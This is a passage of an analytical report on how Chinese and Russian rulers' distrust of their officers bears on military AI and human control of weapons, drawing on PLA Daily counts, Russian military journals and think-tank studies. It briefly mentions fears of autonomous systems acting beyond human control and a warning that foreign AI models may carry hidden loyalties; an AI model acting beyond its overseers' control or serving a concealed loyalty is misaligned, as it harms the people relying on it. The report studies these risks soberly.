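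Lim acknowledges that the problem is smaller for systems that rely on sensors, because a camera used to find a ship does not depend on readiness reports from frightened officers. Purges reduce the reliability of software that advises a ruler on whether his army can win, but they do much less harm to software that finds targets. This could weaken the case for human control, since a ruler who can't believe his officers could have more reason to trust a weapon that detects the enemy with its own sensors than a program that summarises what his officers say. Nothing in the public record shows that Xi reasons this way.

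A ruler who distrusts his commanders can also use AI to assess them rather than replace them. On 4 December the PLA Daily called for digital and intelligent tools to help the army judge its officers, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *解放军报：确保枪杆子始终掌握在对中共忠诚可靠者手中*. The commentary said the new promotion rules would help keep the army under the control of people loyal to the Party. If such tools worked, Xi would have less need to replace his officers with machines, though the officers would have even less freedom to act on their own judgement.

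### Moscow's headquarters and its watchers

Russia has no equivalent of the Chinese Party committee. The General Staff plans and directs operations from Moscow, and in January 2023 the defence ministry put its chief, Valery Gerasimov, in direct command of the war in Ukraine. Counterintelligence officers from the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main domestic successor to the KGB, watch the armed forces for spies, crime and disloyalty. They answer to the FSB, not to the commanders they watch. They can end a commander's career, but they don't approve his plan of attack as a Chinese commissar does. In 2016 Putin also created the National Guard, an armed force outside the defence ministry.

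Luzin argues in *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army* that the leadership's distrust of the army limits what Russia can do with military AI. The essay, written for the online journal Riddle, appears to predate the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Luzin also describes distrust between ranks within the army. He expects lower-level officers in a unified command network to keep passing information and responsibility for combat decisions upwards until headquarters is overloaded. As an example, he cites the deployment of Russian peacekeepers to Nagorno-Karabakh in autumn 2020, when the national defence control centre in Moscow directly managed even their journey from a base in the Volga region to the airfield.

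A single troop movement is weak evidence, and Moscow might take an interest in a politically delicate mission anyway. Luzin also gives more ordinary reasons for slow progress, such as command systems that do not work well together, a shortage of electronic components and poor pay. The defence ministry's main institute in the field advertised for an applied mathematics researcher at the equivalent of roughly $400 to $540 a month. Weak technology could keep people in charge regardless of what the Kremlin thinks of its officers.

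Luzin warns that officers may follow a machine's recommendations mechanically to avoid responsibility for the decision. He says Russian military theorists recognise this risk. An officer who approves every recommendation is in the loop but exercises no judgement. Luzin also warns that officers may ignore the system completely because they think its designers know nothing about real battle.

### The Wagner mutiny

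The most serious armed challenge to Putin came from a force the state had paid for. Wagner, a private military company led by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, had fought for Russia in Syria, Africa and Ukraine. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered irregular formations to sign contracts that would bring them under its authority, and Prigozhin refused. On 24 June his men occupied the headquarters of the Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don and sent an armed column towards Moscow. They shot down several military aircraft and killed their crews. Prigozhin turned the column back that evening after Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, brokered a deal.

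Few ground troops tried to stop the column. Some commanders may have lacked orders or suitable forces. Others may have preferred to wait and see who won, which is the kind of disloyalty that Paine's models describe. A ruler could see that day as a reason to want armed machines, because his own would not have stood aside, or as a reason to fear them, because Wagner could have used them to march with fewer men.

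The Kremlin responded by tightening its hold on people and organisations. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later, and the state absorbed much of Wagner. General Sergei Surovikin, who had close ties to Wagner, lost command of the aerospace forces. Within days of the mutiny, the head of the National Guard announced that his force would receive tanks and other heavy weapons. All of this concerned who commanded and supplied armed men. It is good evidence that Putin values central control, but it does not bear directly on whether a drone operator should approve each strike.

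### What centralised command cost other armies

*The Dictator's Army* (2015), by the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, compares North with South Vietnam, and Iraq with Iran during their war in the 1980s. It looks at how each regime promoted officers, trained troops, arranged command and handled information. Regimes that guard against coups tend to promote loyal officers, restrict realistic training, keep decisions at the top and discourage commanders from talking to one another. These practices make it harder for tanks, infantry and artillery to fight together.

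South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, chose commanders for their loyalty and dealt with some of them outside the normal chain of command. He also discouraged them from taking heavy casualties. At Ap Bac in January 1963, his troops had armoured vehicles and American helicopters but failed to trap a much smaller communist force. Despite these precautions, Diem's generals overthrew and killed him that November. South Vietnam's 1st Division later fought much better than most of the country's other divisions under more capable leadership. This supports Talmadge's view that organisation matters, because the divisions shared a country, an enemy and an American supplier.

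Saddam Hussein kept similarly tight control over Iraq's army when he invaded Iran in 1980. He loosened it gradually as the war went badly, most of all after Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986. He gave selected units, above all the Republican Guard, better training and gave their commanders more freedom. Iraqi forces retook Faw in less than two days in April 1988. Iran's new rulers had meanwhile purged the shah's officers and built up the Revolutionary Guards alongside the regular army, and the two forces often coordinated poorly.

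Saddam relaxed control only after heavy defeats, and he favoured the troops he trusted most. By analogy, a ruler losing a war might give autonomous weapons to a loyal guard before an ordinary division. But Saddam had no such weapons, so he could improve his units only by giving officers more freedom. A modern ruler might hope to improve them with software instead. Talmadge's cases can show how centralised control weakens an army, and so why a ruler might want this alternative, but not whether the software would work.

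An army can have political officers and still let its commanders take the initiative in battle. North Vietnam's army had political officers and belonged to a communist party, as China's does, but its leaders had little fear of a coup, trained their troops hard and gave lower commanders considerable freedom. Xi's treatment of his generals is therefore better evidence of distrust than the presence of a political officer in every company.

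### From distrusted colonels to machines

A ruler who forbids a colonel to attack without permission may see no contradiction in letting a missile choose between two tanks. He fears the colonel's discretion mainly because the colonel, unlike a machine, has aims of his own.

A ruler may also centralise command because he wants to know what his forces will do. A trained system can be less predictable than a colonel, since it may respond to an unfamiliar situation in a way that neither the ruler nor its makers expected. A Chinese commander must justify himself to his committee and knows that the Party can promote, dismiss or prosecute him, but none of this can influence a drone. Because the Party controls its army through promotion and punishment, it has a reason to keep a named officer responsible for every weapon.

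The institutions of both countries are consistent with either account. Even the second account implies only part of what meaningful human control requires, because an officer can be responsible for a weapon without being able to stop it.

Stronger evidence would be a rule on whether operators may abort an attack without asking permission, and a record of what happened to those who did. If a regime punishes missed targets more severely than mistaken strikes, operators have a strong reason not to abort, even when they are able to.

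## What Chinese military writers say about machines and command

Chinese officers and defence scholars have published thousands of articles on intelligentized warfare, the PLA's term for war in which artificial intelligence shapes sensing, decisions and weapons. These articles matter because the PLA has explained little itself. Bresnick (2024) pointed out in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that it had released no official guidance on its concepts for fighting such a war. Most of the writers address other Chinese officers and experts, so they have less reason than a diplomat to make a show of restraint. In the army's newspaper they insist that a commander must make the final decision, and in specialist journals they worry that the machines will fail. Some serving officers nevertheless want machines to assign and carry out strikes with little human help.

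### The promise in PLA Daily

Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, measured how often writers in PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, promise to keep commanders in charge. He collected more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. He used keywords on AI, command and Party control to select about 57,000, then searched their full text for combinations of words and nearby phrases. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human commander, rather than a machine, the final decision or the responsibility for it. Typical phrases were "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop".

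The number of PLA Daily articles on AI that affirmed the commander's authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, or 3.4 times. Over the same period, all articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513, or 2.6 times. The share affirming the commander's authority therefore rose from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. If that share had stayed the same, PLA Daily would have published about 117 such articles in 2025, so most of the increase came from the general growth in writing about AI. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, and the share of those affirming the commander's authority rose only slightly. The army has kept affirming that authority as its enthusiasm for AI has grown, but with little more emphasis than before.

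Nobody sorted the articles by hand, and Lim presents his figures as a measure of how often PLA Daily frames the matter in a certain way. A keyword search can count descriptions as endorsements. For example, a writer explaining American rules on human-in-the-loop weapons may use the phrase without recommending the practice to the PLA.

Chinese military writers' promise to keep humans in command has changed little. A PLA Daily writer in 2018 called the human the "leading factor" in war. Another argued in 2025 that AI cannot settle who holds command and who answers for it, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. In this account, AI sorts information and drafts and screens options, and the commander chooses among them.

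PLA Daily writers allow for autonomy. They describe the familiar progression from a human in the loop to a human out of it, in which the commander delegates limited autonomy and keeps the authority to intervene. This is far from a promise that someone will judge each attack. A commander may also have the authority to recall his drones but be unable to do so when the enemy jams the link.

The commander in these articles is a different person from the operator. The PLA could deny a junior soldier at a drone console any right to refuse a strike and still keep its promise. The newspaper defends the place of officers in the chain of command, which is compatible with strong operator judgement but does not require it.

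### Military reasons and political ones

PLA Daily writers defend human command mostly on military grounds. Lim found that arguments about commanding and fighting outnumber those about Party control of the army by well over 20 to one. This ratio is the strongest textual evidence against a purely political motive. If human command were mainly meant to protect Xi from his own army, one might expect writers in a Party-controlled newspaper to say more about the Party.

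Lim warns against reading too much into it. Professional responsibility and Party control are not separate in the PLA, so an officer can pursue a political purpose in tactical terms. An officer who insists that no algorithm can replace a commander is defending the standing of his own profession, perhaps against politicians as well as software.

An interest of that kind would belong to the officers rather than the ruler, like the resistance that Horowitz saw behind the American failure to fund the X-47B. Lim finds almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders with AI. He concludes that if Xi is making this change, Xi is imposing it against the army's stated position.

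The ratio also depends partly on vocabulary. An article about AI and command can hardly avoid words such as "commander" and "battlefield", but its author can take the Party's authority for granted and not mention it. Some imbalance would therefore appear whatever the writers' motives were.

Chinese military researchers seem to take that authority for granted elsewhere as well. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 PLA-affiliated journals, along with officers' public statements and press reports. They found nothing specifically about making military AI "politically reliable". Other Chinese government departments issued rules on AI-generated content in the same period, including penalties for output that defames the PLA. Wang and colleagues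 suggest that the PLA may assume that any AI it uses already meets political requirements. If so, we can infer little from the gap in the journals about whether Party leaders fear disloyal machines.

PLA Daily is the organ of the Central Military Commission and publishes only authorised material. Lim therefore treats its articles as evidence of the PLA's public commitments. They are not evidence of what individual officers believe or would do under fire. The commitment has lasted more than eight years and is addressed mainly to the army itself, but it has required no sacrifice from the PLA. No article obliges the army to give up a weapon, and a high command that was losing a war over Taiwan could quickly abandon the promise.

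### Fears of unreliable machines

Writers in Chinese journals go into more detail about what could go wrong. Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language articles on military AI published from 2020 to 2022 and analysed the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using it. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, researchers in the defence industry 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. More than three-quarters appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies.

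Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discuss obstacles, so they are not a measure of how worried Chinese experts were on average. They also predate the wide use of large language models. He sometimes had to infer a worry from a recommendation, reasoning that open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. An author who urges the army to digitise its records is probably implying that it has not done so, but he may only be seeking more funding for his institute.

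Many of the fears concern force that nobody ordered. The writers described the AI of the time as fit for narrow tasks with clear boundaries, and some said it could not tell combatants from civilians. They worried that commanders would not trust a neural network's recommendation because they would not understand how it was reached. An enemy could also trick such a network into mistakes with misleading inputs. Several writers feared that a system beyond human control could escalate a crisis, and others warned that unreliable autonomous weapons could make war between great powers more likely. Writers also warned that such weapons could hit civilians or the PLA's own troops.

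Problems with the PLA's data added to these doubts. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military kept some of its records on paper and seldom digitised them. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data to train weapons on. Exercises produce some data, but they are smaller and less intense than real fighting. Even a war might not fill the gap quickly, because confusion and enemy deception make sensor data hard to label. For example, analysts cannot teach a machine to tell tanks from decoys if they are unsure which ones the sensors recorded.

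The PLA also could not easily tell whether a weapon was ready. Some authors wrote that no programme of tests can cover every situation an autonomous weapon may meet in war, and that testing can be dangerous. China lacked common standards for testing intelligent weapons and collecting data. A drone that passes tests on its own needs to be tested again in a swarm, because the communications and software that link the drones can fail even when each drone works.

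Some writers feared that an enemy who broke into a network could take control of the systems connected to it, and that the defender might not know whether the enemy was already inside. A human supervisor could limit the damage only if the intruder had not disabled the means of stopping the weapon.

The writers also worried about lost communications, but they disagreed about what to do. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its ground station, and long-range links to underwater vehicles are difficult or impossible to maintain. Some writers wanted better networks, including ones that rearrange themselves when the enemy destroys part of them. Others wanted more autonomy so that the machines could carry on without a link, which shows that fear of losing control can also lead a military to accept less human control.

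These reasons for caution are the PLA's own. Nobody abroad demanded them, and the writers were mostly explaining to Chinese colleagues why a weapon might not work. But Bresnick notes that these reasons largely match the American defence department's concerns, so they have little to do with autocracy. They also depend on the state of the technology. Most of the writers wanted to overcome the obstacles so that China could build such systems, because they saw AI as its best chance of overtaking the United States.

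### Officers who want machines to do more

More recent accounts still describe Chinese military writers as cautious. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026), a policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, reports that Chinese analysts place relatively little trust in AI and stress human intervention, though mainly when they write about nuclear command. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens 2025) reports that PLA researchers regard AI-enabled battlefield command as a distant goal. The obstacles include biased and unreliable systems, a lack of trustworthy data and what Nouwens calls political risk. She adds that if corruption in the senior ranks continues, the leadership could come to want such a system anyway, to bypass disloyal officers.

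The officers whom Wang and colleagues cite are more eager. Many write about using AI to complete the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to attacking it) faster than an enemy can react. Gao and Chen, of an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, proposed a model that resembles how a delivery company dispatches orders. The army would issue a list of targets as they appear, instead of deciding in advance which weapon will attack which target. Software would estimate the damage each available weapon could do, assign the strikes, coordinate fire from several services and complete the kill chain autonomously.

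Under this proposal, a person could still approve the list. Gao and Chen call their software a decision-support system, but it does more than advise, because it assigns strikes. If it adds targets faster than anyone can examine them, approval becomes a formality.

Gao and Chen wrote in PLA Daily, where Wang and colleagues found one or two articles a month on strengthening kill chains with AI. The newspaper also publishes assurances that the commander makes the final decision. A writer could hold both views if the commander makes that decision early, when he sets the aim of an operation and the rules for choosing targets, and software handles everything after that. This arrangement would be consistent with the assurances but leave little room for meaningful human control.

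Major General Zeng Haiqing, of the Henan Provincial Military District, has described swarms of cheap drones that divide up their tasks through autonomous decision-making systems and overwhelm an enemy's defences. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology expect such swarms to become the "main actors" in war as their autonomy improves. The same researchers appear more worried about American autonomous weapons than Chinese ones. They warn that a "hegemonic country", evidently the United States, will find it easier to intervene abroad once it deploys these weapons widely.

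Nothing shows that the PLA has put these ideas into practice. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion in PLA publications, and no concrete results, on using AI to speed up combat decisions or to make machines fight together. They also found little attention to escalation or to AI acting beyond human control, both of which had worried many earlier writers. The change may be smaller than it looks. Bresnick's search terms paired AI with words such as "deterrence" and "strategic stability", so they were bound to turn up articles about escalation, while much of the newer sample consists of papers on radar, navigation and drone formations by engineers, who have no particular reason to discuss it.

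The newer writers also recognize that machines make mistakes. Some warn that AI may change the fog of war without clearing it, because an enemy can feed it false signals, maps and videos. Others fear that commanders will see only what the software selects for them, or that the software will make errors so unlike human ones that nobody thinks to look for them. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argues that since an AI model cannot take responsibility for its actions, its users must understand its limits and decide in advance who is accountable, and he proposes better training for officers as the remedy.

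Training matters because the PLA has a low opinion of many of its officers. It has long complained of the "five incapables", meaning officers who struggle to assess a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or cope with the unexpected. PLA Daily's defence of the commander's judgement depends on that judgement being good. A leader who took the five incapables seriously could conclude that a machine needs only to perform better than a poor officer.

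The PLA could also speed up decisions through mission command, which its doctrine already prescribes. In *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) describe PLA researchers who favour it because they expect new technology and large volumes of battlefield data to overwhelm commanders at the top. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues expect the PLA to adopt it unevenly because Beijing prefers centralised control. If the Party gives machines the fast decisions that it does not trust junior officers to make, its effort to keep political control over those officers will reduce human control over weapons.

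Foreign wars add to the pressure on the PLA to adopt AI. Liu reported in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that, after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a PLA Daily commentary urged the army to integrate AI faster and said that AI-driven warfare had reached a "turning point". The PLA has so far remained cautious even though it believes it is behind the United States. That caution would be harder to maintain if Chinese officers became convinced that an enemy's autonomous weapons were winning battles.

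### False reports and the software that relies on them

Lim argues that Xi's purges encourage frightened officers to file false reports, which then mislead the AI systems that support command decisions. His argument would be stronger if Chinese officers made it themselves, and he searched PLA Daily for signs that they do.

He found many articles on each half of the problem. About 340 link AI to training data, data quality or related matters, including nine in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. Writers warn, for instance, that a model trained on skewed data may direct fire at secondary targets, or that a system may score well in evaluation and perform badly in use. PLA Daily also prints 50 to 70 articles a year containing terms for false or concealed reporting. The specific term for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026.

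Lim tried several combinations of search terms and found well over a hundred articles on AI and data integrity, but none that connected the pressure a purge puts on officers to lie with the quality of the data that military AI would use. The articles dealt with fraud in civilian statistics, enemy manipulation or technical faults in datasets.

Perhaps no one can publish the connection because it would mean blaming the chairman's own campaign, or perhaps Chinese officers have not noticed it. Lim says that open sources cannot settle which is true, but he thinks the first possibility is damaging enough, since an army cannot debate a problem in its press if it is not allowed to name it there. It might still discuss the problem in classified meetings. The commission recently warned against fabricating training results, so its members know that officers lie.

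The political scientist Eddie Yang has studied a related problem among civilians. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), he describes a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", a trade-off between repression and information. People who fear punishment watch what they say, so their data is less useful for training AI. Using an AI experiment and a dataset on Chinese censorship, Yang found that AI censors less accurately where there has been more censorship and repression. He later called this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

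Yang's evidence concerns citizens and censorship, so it supports Lim's argument only by analogy. Officers who lie add false information to the data, rather than leaving gaps as silent citizens do. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that a government could train its censorship software on posts from foreign platforms such as X and Facebook, where people speak more freely, although this too has limits. The Chinese military could not do the same for readiness reports, because no foreign platform holds honest ones on its brigades.

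False reports can badly mislead planning software. Suppose that 60 of an army's 100 brigades are ready to fight, and that the commanders of 30 others falsely claim that theirs are too. Software that accepts these claims will count 90 ready brigades. If it picks three of the 90 at random for an operation, the chance that all three are ready is only about 29 per cent. More reports from the same commanders would not help, because their errors all overstate readiness.

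AI could let the leadership rely less on what officers say. Wang and colleagues write that army, navy and air force units already report using AI to manage their warehouses. An automatic count of shells is harder to inflate than a commander's opinion of his troops. But automatic counts cannot measure much of what decides whether a brigade can fight, such as morale or the competence of its officers.

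The leadership learns whether an autonomous weapon works largely from officers, even if the weapon itself relies on sensors instead of officers' reports. An officer who is afraid to report a failed exercise could claim that the weapon found its targets when it had missed half of them. Leaders who fear unreliable machines will be cautious only about the failures they hear of, so if they believed such a report, they might remove the human supervisor from a weapon that still needed one.

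## What Russian military writers say about machines and command

The Soviet army was already building automated command systems in the 1970s, so Russian officers who write about AI today are continuing an old discussion. Defence ministry officials promise, much as PLA Daily does, that a commander will make the final decision. Other Russian writers expect machines to take over many combat decisions. Both groups mostly discuss what machines can do and rarely consider whether the Kremlin can trust its officers.

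### Automation and "intellectualization"

Russian writers distinguish automation, in which a machine follows rules that people wrote in advance, from "intellectualization", in which it learns and can make decisions with incomplete information. Most of the Russian army's experience is with automation. According to *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025), even the most advanced traditional Russian systems for planning and managing operations apply fixed rules and do not learn.

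Vasily Burenok, a reserve major general who heads the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences, defended the distinction between true AI and other programmed devices in April 2021 in Voennaya Mysl (Military Thought), the General Staff's flagship journal. According to *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021), he complained that journalists and military writers call almost any programmed device AI. In his view, true AI can reprogram itself to deal with situations its designers did not foresee.

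Burenok argued that it is easier to have algorithms control a weapon than command an army. A weapon has a narrow task, but a commander works with incomplete information in situations that don't repeat themselves, so nobody can write algorithms to cover them all. He concluded that, for now, automation can only prepare the information a commander uses to make decisions.

This argument is a stronger case for keeping human commanders than for keeping human gunners. If algorithms suit narrow tasks, recognising a tank and firing at it is a better candidate for automation than deciding whether to attack a town. Burenok expected AI to run swarms of drones that destroy enemy equipment, and to help distribute targets among weapons. Yet he ended by warning that letting any system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms is "a very risky path" for its designer and for all humanity.

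### The Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex

Work based his claim that authoritarian regimes drift towards full automation partly on the Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex, which linked sensors to missiles, aircraft and other long-range weapons. Of the sources used here, *Recce-Strike Complexes in Soviet Theory and Practice* (Vego, 1990), a study for the US Army's Soviet Army Studies Office, describes the complex most fully.

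Soviet planners wanted to destroy NATO's nuclear delivery systems before NATO could use them, and to hit armoured units before they reached the battle. They had previously reconnoitred a target twice, before planning an attack and again just before the strike, but a tank battalion could move in the interval. The complex was supposed to shorten this delay. Reconnaissance aircraft and other sensors would send data to a mobile control centre, where computers would help to select the most suitable weapon, and the centre would then pass it the target. The cycle was to take no more than 6 to 10 minutes, and in good conditions artillery could hit a target two minutes after someone had recognised it.

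Soviet bloc and Western sources describe the aim as a "fully automated system", which gives Work's claim some support. But Vego cites a Soviet definition of automated weapons control as a "man-machine system". Crews worked alongside the software at command posts, and designers were supposed to match the flow of information to what they could physically handle. In the artillery, an experienced officer went forward to an observation post and decided on the spot which targets to engage. "Fully automated" seems to have referred more to the links between sensors, computers and weapons than to the absence of people.

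Work's evidence is also indirect. Soviet authors wrote about American projects such as Assault Breaker, never directly about their own complexes, and Vego inferred Soviet thinking from what they wrote. Some of the talk of full automation may therefore describe what Soviet officers believed the Americans were building.

Vego had little doubt that the Soviet Union had developed complexes of its own, beginning with the navy, but thought they were probably less advanced than the American ones. Computers were a serious weakness. Soviet minicomputer makers guaranteed only 200 hours of error-free operation, while the world standard was 20,000 to 40,000, and the country had hardly any broad computer networks. With this equipment, the Soviet military needed people to run the system whatever its leaders wanted.

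Vego's study does contain a political argument, but it counts against Work's conclusion. Soviet authorities strictly controlled who could use the large computer centres and transfer data. Vego expected resistance to smaller, dispersed computers because they would give their users more independence. If he was right, fear of losing control slowed automation. However, this was an American analyst's forecast, and he quotes no Soviet officer who gave that reason. His argument also concerns central control over officers, not operator judgement.

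The evidence shows that Soviet planners wanted a very fast system with as much automation as they could get. The reason given in the sources is that targets move, and the evidence doesn't show that distrust of their soldiers was a motive.

### Two expectations about combat decisions

Russian defence ministry officials still reserve the final decision for a person. They say AI should give people better information and help them decide faster, without replacing them (Bendett, 2023, *Russian military debates AI development and use*). In March 2023 the ministry released a public document that requires human control over many aspects of military AI, which is a weaker commitment than requiring human approval of every attack.

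Other authors expect more from AI. Puranen and Kukkola cite Stepshin and Anikonov (2021) and Serzhantov, Smolovyi and Terent'ev (2022) for the claim that AI can make decisions in war's uncertain, quickly changing conditions. Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitskiy, head of the General Staff Academy, wrote in Voennaya Mysl in January 2021 that the armed forces should adopt self-learning AI for purposes ranging from weapons management to strategic forecasting and decision-making. In the same journal that year, Goncharov and Riabov called AI the main direction for developing military robots. Puranen and Kukkola cite their article and a 2023 article by Admiral Nikolai Evmenov, then commander of the navy, when they describe a future where robots choose targets and act on them independently.

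Bendett describes a version of this future in which people would be on the loop rather than in it, watching the battle, checking robots' decisions and monitoring attack commands. He adds that some Russian experts think their military intends to move completely from human to machine decision-making.

The two groups overlap. Vitaly Davydov, deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, a state body that funds ambitious military technology, said in April 2020 that robots would eventually replace human fighters because they act faster, more accurately and more selectively. But Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, reports that Davydov also thought people would always have to set the machines' tasks and control their actions. Much of the disagreement is about timing. Puranen and Kukkola cite authors including Galkin and Stepanov, who wrote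 about the safety of military AI in *Voennaya Mysl* in 2021, for the view that autonomous combat robots are a challenge for the next 10 to 15 years.

Nadibaidze's study, published a month before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, describes the debate when Russian ambitions for military robots were highest. In 2014 the defence ministry adopted a programme to make 30 per cent of the army's combat power robotic, with partial or full autonomy, by 2025. In May 2021 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said Russia had begun producing robots that could fight autonomously. But Nadibaidze found that the unmanned vehicles in use were still remotely controlled.

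She attributes Russia's interest in autonomy to its long borders, its shortage of soldiers, its smaller defence budget than America's or China's, and its wish to be recognised as a great power. Officials also said that robots would save soldiers' lives. She does not list a ruler's distrust of his officers, which the substitution thesis would lead one to expect.

In 2019 Sergei Abramov, an industrial director at the state arms company Rostec, said that many of the weapons the company was developing could select a target, but that a person who switched one to fully autonomous mode had to be 100 per cent certain that the target was right. But the operator would make this judgement only once, before the weapon began to act by itself. Meaningful human control would also require a way to stop the weapon if the situation changed.

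Nadibaidze contrasts Shoigu's enthusiasm with Vladimir Putin's apparent distrust of AI. Putin had said that threats from AI were difficult to predict, and in 2020 he said that AI could not be president because it had no heart, soul, compassion or conscience. These remarks are weak evidence about weapons, because a president who believes that no machine could do his job could still be willing to let one do a sergeant's job.

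### What the war changed

Before February 2022, the debate was varied and the number of AI projects was growing. Bendett describes how sanctions and the departure of many IT workers then forced the ministry to look for replacements for what it had lost. During the war, Russian officers also had to find and hit targets before the Ukrainians did, which was a more pressing problem than the robot armies of the 2030s.

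*How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, draws on Russian military journals, official statements and more than 150 Telegram channels. It describes a Russian effort since the early 2000s to build one automated system that would link headquarters, sensors and weapons. In the published designs, an AI component forecasts how far and how fast an attack will advance and what losses to expect. It then generates alternative plans, and the commander chooses one.

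Russian specialists consider AI much better at some parts of this work than others. On a scale of technology readiness from 1 (basic research) to 9 (proven in use), they rate the processing of images, sound and other sensor data, which helps weapons recognise targets, at 6 to 9. They rate text analysis at only 1 to 3, and the military has no certified tools for it. These are Russian self-assessments, and CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (2024) cautions that it is often hard to tell whether Russia has used AI-enabled weapons, including in Ukraine.

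If the ratings are roughly right, keeping the promise to leave decisions to commanders requires little sacrifice at present, because software can barely interpret a written order, let alone replace the officer who issues it. Target recognition is more mature, and machines could soon replace an operator's judgement there.

Organisation holds the army back as well. CSIS attributes the slow progress of the unified system less to technology than to the way the ministry works. The ministry relies on Soviet-era state institutes that are good at missiles but poor at software. These institutes still send paper questionnaires to many organisations to find out what users need, and responsibility for the data is divided among several bodies. A tactical command system that went into production by 2018 had unreliable links and little resistance to jamming. People remain central to Russian command partly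 because the ministry has not managed to build an automated alternative.

During the war, Russia has put more effort into smaller programs for particular tasks. One of them, Glaz/Groza, does for artillery much of what Soviet planners had imagined. A drone pilot puts a crosshair on a target and clicks to mark it. The software works out the coordinates and sends them to a colleague's tablet, which calculates how the guns should fire. An officer receives the complete fire mission and sends it to the gunners. After the first shell lands, the pilot marks the impact and the software corrects the aim. The time from detection to impact has fallen from hours to a few minutes, but one person still picks the target and another sends the order to fire.

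Russia's reliance on human control may not last. CSIS lists that reliance, with only limited autonomy, among the obstacles to expanding Russia's unmanned forces. In early 2025 Russian military scholars admitted that the army still had no complete system for managing its drones, and estimated that the army was one and a half to two years behind Ukraine. An army that wants to fly many more drones than its good pilots can operate has a strong reason to automate, whatever its leaders think of those pilots.

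The Russian command has also found a way to watch operators more closely. Since 2025 the defence ministry has been collecting drone footage and strike records in databases, with each pilot's videos linked to a personal identification number. CSIS describes the system as leaving no opportunity to falsify results, though the ministry presented it in what was probably a propaganda video. If it works, a general no longer has to rely on what a drone unit says it destroyed. The system addresses false reporting by monitoring operators rather than replacing them, though the same footage also trains AI that may one day do part of their job.

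Russian commanders have good reason to worry about foreign software. In early 2025, a doctored version of AlpineQuest, a hiking app that troops used for maps, was secretly copying their locations and contacts. Domestic programs have begun to replace such tools, but Russian developers also adapt foreign AI models for military use, including the American Llama and the Chinese Qwen, and run them on closed systems. Forethought's warning about hidden loyalties would apply to models like these. A closed system makes outside interference harder but would not remove a flaw already built into the model. Russia has evidently decided that it needs these models despite this risk.

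### Reliability, responsibility and distrust

Five studies of Russian writing since the Soviet period, by Fink, Nadibaidze, Bendett, Puranen and Kukkola, and CSIS, give a rough idea of which arguments for human control are common. Doubts about what machines can do appear in all five. The principle that a person must command or take responsibility appears clearly in three, those by Nadibaidze, Bendett and CSIS, though officials usually state it as a rule without defending it. Fink reports that Burenok also appeals to responsibility, but he is referring to the people who design AI rather than those who command with it. No Russian military writer in the five studies gives the danger of disloyal officers or a coup as a reason either to keep people in control or to replace them.

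This count is of studies rather than articles, and the studies overlap, with several covering Burenok's work. The silence about disloyalty also proves little, because Russian officers may be no freer than PLA Daily's writers to raise the subject in print. But the count does show that Russian writers can explain their caution to one another without mentioning the ruler's security.

Most of the reliability arguments will weaken as the machines improve, but some defence ministry researchers make a claim that would not. According to Bendett, they argue that a neural network learns only from experts' knowledge and official documents and manuals, so it will miss the inventive or risky solution that a person under pressure might find. In their view, no program can hold, even in principle, the lifetime of experience that a human commander draws on.

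The claim is open to doubt, since large language models now learn from far more than manuals. Bendett noted in 2023 that Russian military academics had published little about such models. Even if the researchers are right, their argument is a reason to value imaginative commanders. It gives little reason to keep a human drone operator, who needs careful attention more than inventiveness when deciding whether a van carries soldiers or a family.

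Outsiders writing about Russia discuss political distrust more than Russian military writers do. Luzin argued that the leadership's distrust of the army limits what it can do with AI, and Vego had expected something similar of Soviet computing. Both thought distrust would hold technology back, while Work thought it would push it forward. Russian military writers don't directly support either view, because they treat machines as a technical problem and leave out the politics.

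### How Russian and Chinese expectations differ

Puranen and Kukkola compared what Russian and Chinese military authors wrote about AI from January 2014 to October 2024, grouping it by theme. They found broad agreement that AI will speed up command, improve weapons and fill the battlefield with robots. But Russian authors usually give AI a supporting role in command and do not favour merging human and machine decision-making. Many Chinese authors look forward to a "hybrid intelligence" in which commanders and AI direct operations together.

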